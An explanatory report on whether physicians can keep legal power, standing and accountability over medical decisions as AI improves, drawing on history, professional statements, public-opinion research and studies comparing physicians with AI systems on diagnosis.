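# Whether Physicians Can Keep Authority over Medical Decisions as AI Improves

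## What physician authority is and how AI could reduce it

Physician authority is a physician's recognised power to make a medical decision or have the last word on it. Physicians name illnesses, order tests, prescribe drugs and decide when a patient can leave hospital. Nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others hold some of these powers, but United States law gives physicians the broadest set. Most patients go along with the physician's decision, and when it turns out badly, a court or medical board can demand an explanation from the physician. Physicians have used software for advice for decades. AI systems now do well enough at diagnosis and choosing treatments that a hospital, insurer or legislature might consider letting an AI system decide.

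In *Medical Authority*, the historian George Weisz (2019) calls the term "authority" ambiguous and lists five meanings: authority over patients, over other health workers, over how hospitals and clinics run, over what counts as a disease or a proper treatment, and over who may practise. It is simpler to see what AI could change by asking whether physicians could lose their legal power, their standing as the people who know best, or their responsibility for the result.

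### Legal power, standing and answerability

For example, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The physician orders an electrocardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. She concludes that he has strained a chest muscle and sends him home. Her legal power lets her order the tests and sign the discharge. Because of her standing, the patient believes her and the nurse does not ask for a second opinion. If he has a heart attack that night, she will have to justify the discharge to his family, the hospital and perhaps a jury.

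The physician could lose her standing with staff and patients but keep her formal authority and legal responsibility. Suppose the hospital installs an AI that reads heart tracings and blood results, and over a year the staff see it detect heart attacks that physicians missed. Nurses start to check the AI's reading first, and patients ask for it. The physician still signs the decisions and is still named in lawsuits, but she is now approving the AI's judgement instead of forming her own.

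A physician could also lose only her legal power. A state might let the AI discharge low-risk patients on its own while holding her responsible, as the department's medical director, for how they fare. A patient might still trust her enough to call the next morning and ask whether the AI was right. Or the state might leave her legal power intact but remove her accountability by passing a statute that shields any physician who follows an approved AI's recommendation. She would still examine the patient, have his trust and sign off on the decision, but if he died, his widow could not hold her to account.

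Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, explains how physicians could lose their standing. While AI remains another tool, like a stethoscope, patients rely on it but trust the physician who interprets it. Once a system outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment, good reasoning requires a physician who knows this to adopt its verdict. Much of the hoped-for gain in safety depends on her doing so, because AI cannot reduce human error if humans keep overruling it when it is right. Hatherley observes that even writers who expect AI to extend physicians' abilities rather than replace them, because machines lack empathy, often accept that it will displace physicians from some central tasks.

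The argument depends on a condition that is hard to meet. A system can read tracings better than physicians do and still lack what this physician learned from watching the man climb onto the bed, or from his wife's remark that he never complains. When the physician has evidence that the machine lacks, she is not obliged to defer to it in that case just because it is more accurate on average. Only testing can settle how often physicians have such evidence and how well they use it.

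Answerability seems more likely to stay with humans, though not necessarily with physicians. Hatherley argues that it makes no sense to blame an AI for a fatal misdiagnosis, so people look instead to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) warns that juries may penalise a physician after a bad outcome whether she accepted the AI's recommendation or overruled it. A physician who must answer for decisions that she has neither the power nor the knowledge to change has little authority over them.

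### How physicians came to have authority

In *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the sociologist Paul Starr traced the power of professions to other people's dependence on their knowledge and competence. He divided this authority into two kinds. Social authority is control over what people do, as when a patient stays in hospital overnight because his physician tells him to. Cultural authority is having one's judgement accepted as true, as when the patient believes his pain comes from his heart and not his stomach because the physician says so.

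The two usually occur together. The political scientist Lars Thorup Larsen, in *No Third Parties* (2016), treats both as conditions of strong professional authority and finds them hard to separate in present-day evidence, although a profession may have gained them at different times. Hospital staff do see patients who show one without the other. A patient may accept that he has had a small heart attack but leave the hospital because nobody else can feed his dog, while another may take his tablets without believing anything the physician told him.

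Cultural authority is close to what this report has called standing, and it is strong in the consulting room. *Online Commentary in Primary Care and Emergency Room Settings*, a study of how physicians talk while they examine patients, cites research by Anssi Peräkylä on patients who disagreed with a diagnosis.

Those patients resisted the physician's conclusion but never contradicted the evidence she described. A patient who can photograph his own electrocardiogram and ask a chatbot about it may be more willing to contradict the evidence.

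Legal power helps a physician command actions but does not guarantee compliance, since a patient may not take a prescribed pill. Institutions and texts can also have cultural authority, because they can shape what people take a symptom to mean. A machine could therefore have it too, whatever the law allows it to do.

For most of the nineteenth century, American physicians had little authority of either kind. The historian James Mohr, in a book excerpted in the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, describes an open market in which anyone could use the title "Dr." and sick people chose among regular physicians, homoeopaths, herbalists and water-cure spas. At any given time, between half and two-thirds of a typical physician's bills were unpaid. In the early 1880s West Virginia became the first state to enforce a restrictive licensing law. A practitioner named Dent, whose diploma came from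 a college that the state board did not consider reputable, kept practising and was fined fifty dollars. He appealed and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a physician but comparatively few people can judge a physician's skill, so patients have to rely on the licence.

A licence gave a physician legal power and strangers a reason to believe him. Science strengthened that reason. Weisz considers the reform of medical education central to the profession's rise around 1900. Laboratory science gained prestige, medical schools had to buy equipment and hire experts, and poorer schools closed. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards, every US state and territory now has a Medical Practice Act that sets the requirements for practising medicine there.

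Field's reasoning could be used for or against AI. It lets a state keep out healers whose competence nobody has checked. But because it bases the privilege of practising on assurance of competence, an AI developer could argue that a long public record of test results assures patients better than a diploma does. A law can also restrict the title instead of the work. Weisz recounts that after Britain's reform of 1858, anyone could treat the sick as long as they did not claim to be a licensed healer. A legislature could likewise let AI treat patients as long as nobody calls it a doctor.

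### Who already limits physicians

In 1934 the American Medical Association, the main US physicians' organisation, declared that "no third parties" must come between patient and physician. Larsen writes that it was mainly concerned about the federal government, though the profession also opposed the entry of corporations and private insurers. He adds that the principle also served physicians' own interests, because a physician who excludes everyone else controls access to the patient.

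Third parties gained influence over medical decisions anyway, and patients gained rights. Under informed consent, a physician must explain a proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and an adult who is able to decide may refuse. The man with chest pain can go home against the physician's advice. His insurer can decline to pay for a heart scan, which for many families has the same effect as forbidding it. The hospital may have a chest-pain protocol that sets which tests the physician orders and how long she observes him.

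Such protocols have a long history. Weisz links their spread to the growth of research, large hospitals and public spending on health care. Once governments were paying, officials compared how different physicians treated similar patients, found wide variation and took it as a sign that someone was doing something wrong. AI threatens an authority that was already partial, and Weisz reports that some historians doubt it ever had a golden age, since patients have questioned physicians' claims from the start.

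The shift to employment has probably done the most to change how new technology reaches American physicians. Takahashi and colleagues write that in the first decade of this century, physicians could decide for themselves when to adopt a new technology, and those who saw no use for AI had little reason to buy it. Most US physicians have since moved from owning a practice to working for a hospital or a corporate health system. Their employers required them to use electronic record systems, and the vendors of those systems are now adding AI to them, so employed physicians may get AI tools they did not choose.

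Takahashi and colleagues advocate more say for physicians, and an employer's control over purchasing does not prove that employed physicians make different decisions about patients' care. But it does mean that physicians can lose influence over the terms on which they work with AI before any law changes. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) foresaw two ways this could happen. Neither requires an AI that diagnoses better than a physician. Insurers that manage care could use AI to decide who gets which treatment, when and for how long, and Sparrow and Hatherley cited evidence that some already did. Hospitals could also fill the hours AI saves with more patients, because administrators can count patients far more easily than they can measure care.

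### From advice to autonomy

Many of the newer medical systems use large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and write answers piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. A likely continuation can be false, so these models can state falsehoods fluently or support claims with references that do not exist.

What such a system does to physician authority depends heavily on where a hospital puts it in the chain of decision. The same software could serve in any of these arrangements:

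| Arrangement | What the AI does for the man with chest pain | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive AI | Estimates his risk of a heart attack and suggests tests | Weighs the estimate and decides |
| Physician review of each case | Proposes that he go home, and drafts the discharge | Approves the draft, or overrides it with a decision of her own, before he leaves |
| Supervision of many cases at once | Discharges him under rules that the physician has accepted | Watches overall results and looks into a sample of cases, or those that the AI flags |
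| Fully autonomous AI | Discharges him | Takes no part |

Physician primacy means that AI may advise but the physician's judgment prevails. Assistive AI and review of each case both preserve it, at least formally. An AI acts autonomously when its output takes effect for a patient without a clinician approving that case, so the legal line is between reviewing each case and supervising many, however closely someone monitors the overall results. Utah has begun to allow autonomous AI in a trial of prescription renewals.

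A physician's role can shift from deciding individual cases to supervising many without any change in the law. A physician who reviews 40 AI drafts in an eight-hour shift has twelve minutes for each. If she must review 480, she has one minute for each and no time to examine anybody. In practice she has become a supervisor, though she keeps the legal power to override every draft and remains answerable for them all.

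Whether physicians can keep their authority depends partly on why professions keep their work. *More Than a Role Dispute*, which is about the challenge to physicians from physician associates, clinicians with shorter training, contrasts the accounts of two sociologists. Eliot Freidson held that medicine owed its dominance to the state, which gave it exclusive control over core areas of health care. Andrew Abbott saw professions competing for tasks by showing that they could do them. On Freidson's account, physicians could keep their legal power as long as legislatures supported them, even if a machine were more accurate. On Abbott's account, the law might only delay the loss of their work to such a machine. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* treats culture as the deepest source of professional power, but one that can weaken when people become wary of professionals instead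 of deferring to them.

A legislature can require that a physician sign the man's discharge, but it cannot make him believe her or give her time to check whether the AI is wrong. The question is which of her legal power, standing and answerability can last as AI improves, and by what means.

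## Choosing which decisions to reserve for physicians

Physicians may be able to keep some decisions without legislation. If patients, nurses and hospital managers all believe that a person must decide whether to stop a ventilator, a hospital that gave the decision to software would risk losing patients and staff, even if the law allowed it. Such a limit is a sociocultural safeguard, which rests on shared norms, professional ethics and public expectation, whether or not a statute backs it.

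In *How public discourse on medical AI shapes governance expectations*, Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied 12,356 posts from January 2022 to December 2024 on Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform. They found the posts by searching hashtags such as "Would you accept AI doctors" and "Will AI doctors replace human doctors". A topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, sorted the posts into eight topics ranging from gene research to share prices. Two researchers then coded 1,000 posts by hand, concentrating on the topic of AI's benefits and risks for society, and read 200 more to check that no new ideas appeared.

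The people posting admired AI's speed and accuracy at diagnosis, but thought that medicine also needs empathy and moral judgement and that machines have neither. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the public "overwhelmingly favors" giving AI technical work, such as analysing scans, and leaving physicians the work that needs those qualities, along with the final authority. The researchers call this division a "socioculturally embedded ethical safeguard".

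A hospital would have to separate two rules that have been combined, physician primacy and task demarcation. Under physician primacy, a radiologist approves every scan report. Task demarcation gives some medical tasks to AI and reserves others for physicians. If reading scans is technical work, task demarcation could let the AI issue the report alone.

The evidence for the norm is weaker than "overwhelmingly" suggests. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many posts supported it, and they acknowledge that some users expected AI to take a dominant role. The hashtags were about replacing doctors, which may have drawn people who wanted to defend them. Coding the posts also required interpretation. For example, two coders disagreed about whether a post on patients' need for emotional support was about humanistic empathy, and they agreed to leave that label off. Weibo's users are disproportionately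 urban and educated. Jiang and colleagues suspect that older, rural and less educated people would value physician-led diagnosis even more, but they have no data on these groups.

They also interpret the resistance to AI as a defence of medicine's moral core rather than doubt about the technology. If they are right, the norm could last even as AI improves, because better AI would remove technical doubts but not a moral objection. But the worries they coded include unreliable answers and reasoning that nobody can inspect, both of which engineers might fix. They also didn't examine what hospitals did, and posts can show that people hold a norm but not that it ever stopped a hospital from automating a decision.

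Jiang and colleagues link the norm to Confucian benevolence, which asks a physician to be compassionate and ethically responsible. They expect Americans to worry more about how algorithms work and who controls personal data, but they could not test this because all their posts came from one Chinese platform. Similar norms also exist in institutions with no Confucian roots.

### Oaths, churches and unions

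The Hippocratic oath gives physicians little help in keeping decisions from a machine. A physician who takes it promises to treat the sick according to his ability and judgement, but nothing in it stops anyone else from treating them. In its only passage on dividing up medical work, he promises to leave cutting for bladder stones to the men who practise that craft. The Declaration of Geneva, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1948 as a modern pledge for physicians, commits them to practise with conscience and dignity. It too covers how physicians should decide, without specifying which decisions they must make.

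The World Medical Association, a federation of national physicians' organisations, endorsed keeping a physician "in the loop" to oversee what AI does in a patient's care when it revised its statement on AI in October 2025.

In *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note on AI, two Vatican departments wrote that decisions about treatment must remain with "the human person" and should not be delegated to AI. Under that rule, a nurse practitioner or the patient could make the decision instead of a physician. In 2024, National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, published a bill of rights on AI that claims a right for patients to receive nursing care from a person and a right for nurses to use their professional judgement.

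The American Medical Association (AMA) has stated the norm most forcefully when addressing insurers' use of AI. In June 2026 its House of Delegates voted to oppose replacing physician review with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in insurers' coverage decisions, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In a 2025 AMA survey, 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance.

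So these organisations agree more about the need for a person than about the need for a physician, and the professional ones each reserve work for their own members. A legislator can cite them to support a rule that a human must decide. To justify reserving a decision for physicians in particular, she would have to show that physicians have training or knowledge that nurses and patients lack.

A union has an advantage over a church or an oath because it can bargain for a clause on AI in a contract with a hospital. An arbitrator can enforce the clause even if the state has no law on the matter.

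### Why a person should decide

Suppose a woman has been unconscious for three weeks after a cardiac arrest, and her physicians are deciding whether to stop the ventilator. The case for reserving this decision for physicians starts from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for doing so. Whoever stops the ventilator has to judge that further treatment would no longer do her any good. Hatherley argues that AI systems lack motivation entirely, so an AI could not stop the ventilator out of concern for her. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on governing autonomous clinical AI, proposes "ethical redlines" around such decisions, marking areas of medicine that stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. It recommends that regulators draw these redlines before hospitals adopt autonomous systems widely.

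But people can also make the moral judgement in advance and apply it with a formula. Since 2002, US transplant centres have ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a score calculated from blood tests. The formula has no moral agency, but people debated which patients it should favour, agreed that the sickest should usually come first, and kept a procedure for patients whose score understates their danger. A surgeon still decides whether to accept a particular liver. Moral agency is therefore a strong reason to have people write the rules and handle the cases they did not foresee, but a weaker reason to have a physician make every decision.

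Trust is a different reason to reserve decisions for physicians. Hatherley distinguishes it from reliance. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine on Monday because she has done so every Monday for a month, but he does not trust her to. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, trusts the family doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Philosophers disagree about whether such trust is confidence in the doctor's goodwill or a belief that she has an obligation to him. On either account, a patient can rely on an AI but not trust it, because it has no goodwill and cannot owe him anything.

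Many patients have no such doctor. The man with chest pain has never met the emergency physician before, and he mostly trusts her licence and the hospital. Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside, so his argument applies better to Brendan than to the emergency department. He also shows only that patients would lose something if AI took over, and a patient might accept that loss in return for fewer missed heart attacks.

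Hatherley adds that trust has practical benefits, since patients who trust a physician are more willing to reveal sensitive information and follow their treatment. Machines may sometimes be better at getting people to reveal such information. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people talked to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person was.

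A third argument concerns accountability. If the ventilator decision was wrong, the woman's family will want someone to explain it and perhaps to lose their licence. *Beyond the Exam* treats this as the main question for governance, because examinations can show whether an AI performs like a physician but not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. But a company or hospital can answer for a machine, as the maker of a faulty pacemaker does. On 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, AMA delegates voted to seek laws that make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. This position is reasonable for defective products, but it also implies that someone other than a physician can answer for what happens to a patient.

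Finally, physicians may know what the patient cares about. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), the AMA holds physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals, but it also writes that "Patients define value." An 80-year-old man with failing kidneys may care more about sleeping at home than about living an extra year on dialysis. His physician can take that into account, but only because he told her. He could tell an AI too, or weigh the options himself once someone has explained them.

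This argument therefore supports the patient's authority at least as much as the physician's. The physician's claim is stronger when the patient cannot speak or needs to talk with someone to work out what he wants. Even then, a daughter who has known him for fifty years may understand him better than a physician who has just met him.

All four arguments also protect physicians' income, and a sceptic may suspect that this is why physicians find them convincing. People on the other side also have money at stake. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a viewpoint predicting that AI alone will probably give better care in cognitive medical work than physicians can, whether or not they use AI. Neal Khosla, chief executive of the AI health company Curai Health, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla co-wrote the viewpoint with academics from the University of Pennsylvania, according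 to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

The AMA writes that it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, but it wants physicians to play a central part in defining which responsibilities stay with them. Its financial interest is a reason to be careful about who makes that choice, though that interest does not make the AMA's argument wrong. A legislature could accept the AMA's reasons and still give the choice to a panel on which practising physicians are a minority.

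### Empathy as a dividing line

People in the Weibo study wanted physicians to keep the work that needs empathy because they believed machines could not do it. Researchers have since found that readers often rate machines' written replies as more empathetic than physicians'.

Ayers and colleagues (2023, JAMA Internal Medicine) took 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered on a public Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals then compared the replies without knowing who had written them. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 79% of their comparisons, and rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the physicians'. But the physicians were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, and their replies averaged 52 words, against the chatbot's 211. The people who had asked the questions did not rate the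 replies.

Most later studies had similar results. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons for the British Medical Bulletin and found that AI was rated more empathetic in 13 of them. Both exceptions were in dermatology. When they pooled the 13 studies with usable data, the AI's advantage was equivalent to roughly two points on a ten-point scale. These studies compared text, so they did not account for a physician's tone of voice or for her noticing that a patient had started to cry, and many used raters who were not patients.

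Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed more than 2,000 people the same medical advice, attributed to a physician, to an AI or to both. People rated the advice less empathetic and less reliable when they believed AI had been involved. A hospital that tells patients who is replying should therefore expect a smaller advantage for AI than the blinded studies found, and perhaps none.

None of these ratings measures whether anyone cares about the patient. An AI can write that it is sorry about a miscarriage, and the words may comfort the patient. A physician who cares about her might also call that evening about a worrying blood result, or argue with the insurer for an hour. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) quotes a division of clinicians' work with patients into emotional care, which includes warmth, genuineness and trust, and cognitive care, which includes explaining an illness and preparing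 a patient for what may happen. A written reply can provide much of the cognitive care. It can also seem warm, but raters cannot tell from the text whether the warmth is genuine.

Which of these matters depends on the reason for reserving the work. If the aim is for patients to feel understood, AI may do some of the work better than a rushed physician, and reserving all of it for physicians could leave patients worse off. If patients are owed the concern of another person, AI can't provide it, however highly its writing is rated. Jiang and colleagues take the second view. They argue that AI must keep to technical functions that neither need human relationships "nor simulate" them, so a chatbot that consoles patients breaks the rule even if patients like it.

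The second view requires that physicians have time to show concern. The cardiologist Eric Topol, a leading advocate of medical AI, hopes that AI will provide this time by relieving physicians of paperwork. Hatherley thinks AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients. Sparrow and Hatherley point to the pressure to see more patients and to the work that AI itself creates. Physicians would have to check the notes it takes, and manufacturers afraid of lawsuits would program it to flag anything that might be relevant, so a physician could end up reading more data than before.

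### Six decisions under five rules

Empathy is one of several criteria for choosing which decisions to reserve for physicians. A severity rule reserves decisions in which a mistake could kill someone or cause serious lasting harm. A reversibility rule reserves decisions in which nobody could correct a mistake in time. A rule based on the stage of care might assign screening and routine follow-up to AI, while physicians diagnose new symptoms and choose treatments. A rule based on proven performance gives AI any decision that it makes at least as well as physicians do in good tests. The table applies these rules and the Weibo study's division of labour to six decisions.

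| Decision | Technical or human work | Severity | Reversibility | Stage of care | Proven performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a blood-pressure drug for a patient with steady readings | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI, if tests support it |
| Report a screening mammogram as normal | AI | Physician | Physician | AI | AI, if tests support it |
| Send the man with chest pain home | Unclear | Physician | Unclear | Physician | AI, if tests support it |
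| Give a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke | AI | Physician | Physician | Physician | AI, if tests support it |
| Choose surgery or radiotherapy for early prostate cancer | Physician | Physician | Physician | Physician | Unclear |
| Stop the ventilator of an unconscious patient | Physician | Physician | Physician | Physician | Physician |

The rules agree on the renewal and the ventilator. They disagree about much of what lies between.

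Reserving the decisions where a mistake could do the most harm is probably the rule most people would think of first, and it would increase harm wherever an AI made fewer of those mistakes. Suppose that physicians wrongly send home 3 in every 1,000 patients with chest pain who are having a heart attack, and that an AI would send home 2. Reserving the decision for physicians would then mean one more missed heart attack per 1,000 of these patients. The rule can also overlook small risks that add up over many decisions. If one prescription renewal in 10,000 caused a serious injury, ten million renewals would seriously injure 1,000 people, though no single renewal looked dangerous.

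Reserving decisions for physicians when mistakes are hard to reverse works well for mammograms. If the AI misses a tumour, nobody may notice until the woman's next screening a year or more later, when it may have spread. The criterion works poorly for strokes, because both treating and waiting can cause irreversible harm. A clot-dissolving drug can cause bleeding in the brain, which is a reason to wait for a physician, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. In a rural hospital with no stroke specialist at night, reserving the decision for one may do more harm than a mistaken prescription.

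A rule that reserves certain stages of care for physicians is easy to write and audit, because hospitals already record whether an appointment is for screening, diagnosis or follow-up. But an appointment can move from one stage to another. A patient who logs in to renew a blood-pressure drug may mention that her chest has felt tight since Sunday, and the routine follow-up then becomes the diagnosis of a new symptom. The rule's safety therefore depends on how reliably the AI notices such changes and refers the patient to a physician.

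Researchers can prove that an AI decides well only if they have something to measure. With the stroke, they can count how many patients recover and how many bleed. Decisions about early prostate cancer are harder to score. In the British ProtecT trial, about 3 in 100 men had died of the disease after 15 years, whether their treatment began with surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring, but the side effects differed, and surgery was more likely to leave a man leaking urine. The better choice for a particular man therefore depends largely on which side effects he would mind most. A test could score how well an AI predicts those side effects, but not whether it chose correctly for him. Researchers could also test a forecast of the chances that the woman on the ventilator will wake, but they have no standard for scoring a decision about whether a small chance is worth taking.

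### Authority earned through evidence

On 13 October 2026 the AMA adopted a version of the performance rule when it released a governance framework for agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Kallur quotes the framework's central principle in a summary for the National Law Review: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework is not binding, but hospitals may well use it as a template.

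The AMA asks clinicians to settle four matters before they use such a system. First, they define the AI's function, including the patients and the setting. For example, it might report normal screening mammograms for women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms at one hospital. Second, they examine the evidence that it can do this for those women, and what happens if it fails. Because a missed cancer can be fatal, the AMA would have them demand stronger evidence than for an AI that drafts appointment letters. Third, they set the limits of its authority and decide who oversees it. They might let it report clearly normal mammograms on its own and have it send every doubtful one to a radiologist. Fourth, they assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. They keep reviewing the evidence and the AI's authority as results come in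 or the technology changes.

The AMA's October principle protects physicians much less than Whyte's remark in June that AI cannot replace their judgement. If Whyte is right, no test result could justify letting the AI file reports alone, but under the AMA's principle a good enough result could. Suppose a large trial finds that radiologists miss 10 cancers in every 10,000 women screened and the AI misses 8, with no more false alarms. A radiologist who still wants to approve every report would need evidence that her approval prevents some of those 8 misses. Developers can run the same kind of trial on another task whenever they release a better model.

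Developers could also apply the principle to physicians. A physician earns her licence through training and examinations, but few hospitals then measure how many heart attacks or tumours she misses. If authority depends on demonstrated performance, a developer can fairly ask why an AI needs a trial to do a task that a radiologist can keep doing without one. The AMA wrote the framework for AI, and it could reasonably answer that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas one radiologist's errors reach only her own patients. This justifies testing AI more strictly, but not leaving physicians' performance unmeasured.

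The principle gives physicians ways to resist handing decisions to AI. Evidence from one population may not hold in another, and a new version of the model may perform worse than the one that passed the trial. A hospital can withdraw the AI's authority if its performance no longer justifies it. Whoever decides how much evidence is enough also has considerable power. A committee of radiologists could keep asking for another trial, while a hospital manager with unfilled radiology posts might accept the vendor's own figures.

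*Beyond the Exam* takes the opposite approach, since its red lines hold regardless of the evidence. A hospital could combine the two approaches. It could permanently reserve decisions like the one about the ventilator for physicians, because no trial can show which choice is right, and use evidence to decide who reads the mammograms. This would protect physicians' role in decisions where people disagree about values, but AI could still take over a large share of everyday medical work, including much of what physicians are now paid to do.

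Once authority over a decision moves to an AI, physicians may find it hard to take back. The JAMA viewpoint predicts that AI's lead over physicians will widen, partly because those who rely on it will lose their skills. In its August document, the AMA wants the profession to keep enough independent expertise to oversee the technology. For mammograms, a hospital would have to keep paying some radiologists to read scans unaided, even though, according to the hospital's own evidence, the AI reads them better.

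## Comparing physicians and AI on the same cases

In October 2026, the AMA proposed that performance should settle who has authority over a medical decision. That would require hospitals to have fair comparisons between physicians and AI. Later that month, Microsoft announced a comparison that looked decisive. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

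The physicians, though, had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. On 56 difficult cases from a New England Journal of Medicine series known for diagnostic puzzles, a version of the system with a budget of $8,000 reached the correct diagnosis roughly four times as often as they did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. Microsoft also ran the test as a simulation, with no patients being treated, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes. A general physician would normally look things up and call a specialist in such a case, so the test is a poor guide to how she would do in her own hospital.

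Before relying on a comparison of physicians and AI, a medical board or hospital should find out what task both sides performed, which physicians took part and with what aids, where the cases came from, who scored the answers, and which model the researchers used. Aids alone can change a score substantially. Primary care physicians answered 48.3% of the 600 questions about medicines in RxQA correctly without reference books and 61.3% with them, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. Sometimes the two sides don't do all the same cases. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on 302 of them, Medical Economics reports.

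### Second opinions in a Boston emergency room

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, offers a stronger comparison. The researchers gave real patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to two experienced internal medicine physicians and to o1, an earlier OpenAI model. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly picked 80 patients from those who came to the emergency room during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published comparison covers 76 of them.

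The researchers took each record as it stood at three moments: when a nurse decided how urgently the patient needed a physician, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission. At each moment, the AI and the two physicians read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, both study authors, had read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish the correct diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. They counted a list as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

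| Moment | AI (o1) | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was statistically significant at the first two moments but not at admission. At triage, the AI succeeded for 51 of the 76 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission, the difference had shrunk to two patients.

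In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI identified a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, and KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the AI was right. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, told the station that the system works with the messy data of a real emergency department. He thought it probably wouldn't have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

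The study is good evidence that an AI can suggest diagnoses from a patient's notes, but much weaker evidence about who should decide what happens next. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Every patient in the sample had been ill enough to be admitted, so the study could not test whether the AI would safely send home someone like the man with chest pain.

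The AI also depended on other people's work. A nurse had measured the patient's pulse and written down the main complaint. By the second moment, the record also contained the emergency physician's examination and her reasoning about the case, so a hospital that removed her would lose much of what the AI had to read. The physicians in the study read the same notes, which makes the comparison fair, but they were giving second opinions on patients they had never met.

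Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the researchers did not examine where the model failed. Its mistakes could be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, and the average would not show this.

Brodeur and colleagues also ran five experiments on written cases, mostly with a preview version of o1:

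- On 143 published diagnostic puzzles, the model included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time.
- On five cases about how to manage a patient, it had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference sources.
- On six older diagnostic cases it scored 97%, against 74% for such physicians, but chance could explain that difference.
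- On 20 virtual patients, it received full marks for presenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for experienced physicians.
- On five questions about the probability of disease, it did about as well as the older GPT-4, and clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

In the virtual patient cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. This result matters more for safety than the full marks do, because a model can write an excellent explanation and still omit a diagnosis such as a heart attack.

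The 55-point gap on the management cases also needs caution because the physicians' scores came from an earlier study and both sides earned points on a checklist. A checklist can reward an answer that mentions everything over a short one that gets the main decision right. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blogger writing as allenlimd argues that the gap doesn't clearly show that the model is better. The researchers themselves seem to have become more careful, since the published title omits the word "superhuman".

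### Simulated care

In June 2026, Nature published two studies in which AI did more of a physician's job than diagnosis. One tested MIRA, a system that can question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and decide on admission inside a simulated hospital record system. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) credits the study to Dyke Ferber and colleagues.

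Ferber and colleagues built 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the same Boston hospital that Brodeur and colleagues used. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A second AI played the patient and used the record to answer questions. Physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulation. MIRA reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of them, four experienced specialists in 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists in 71.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

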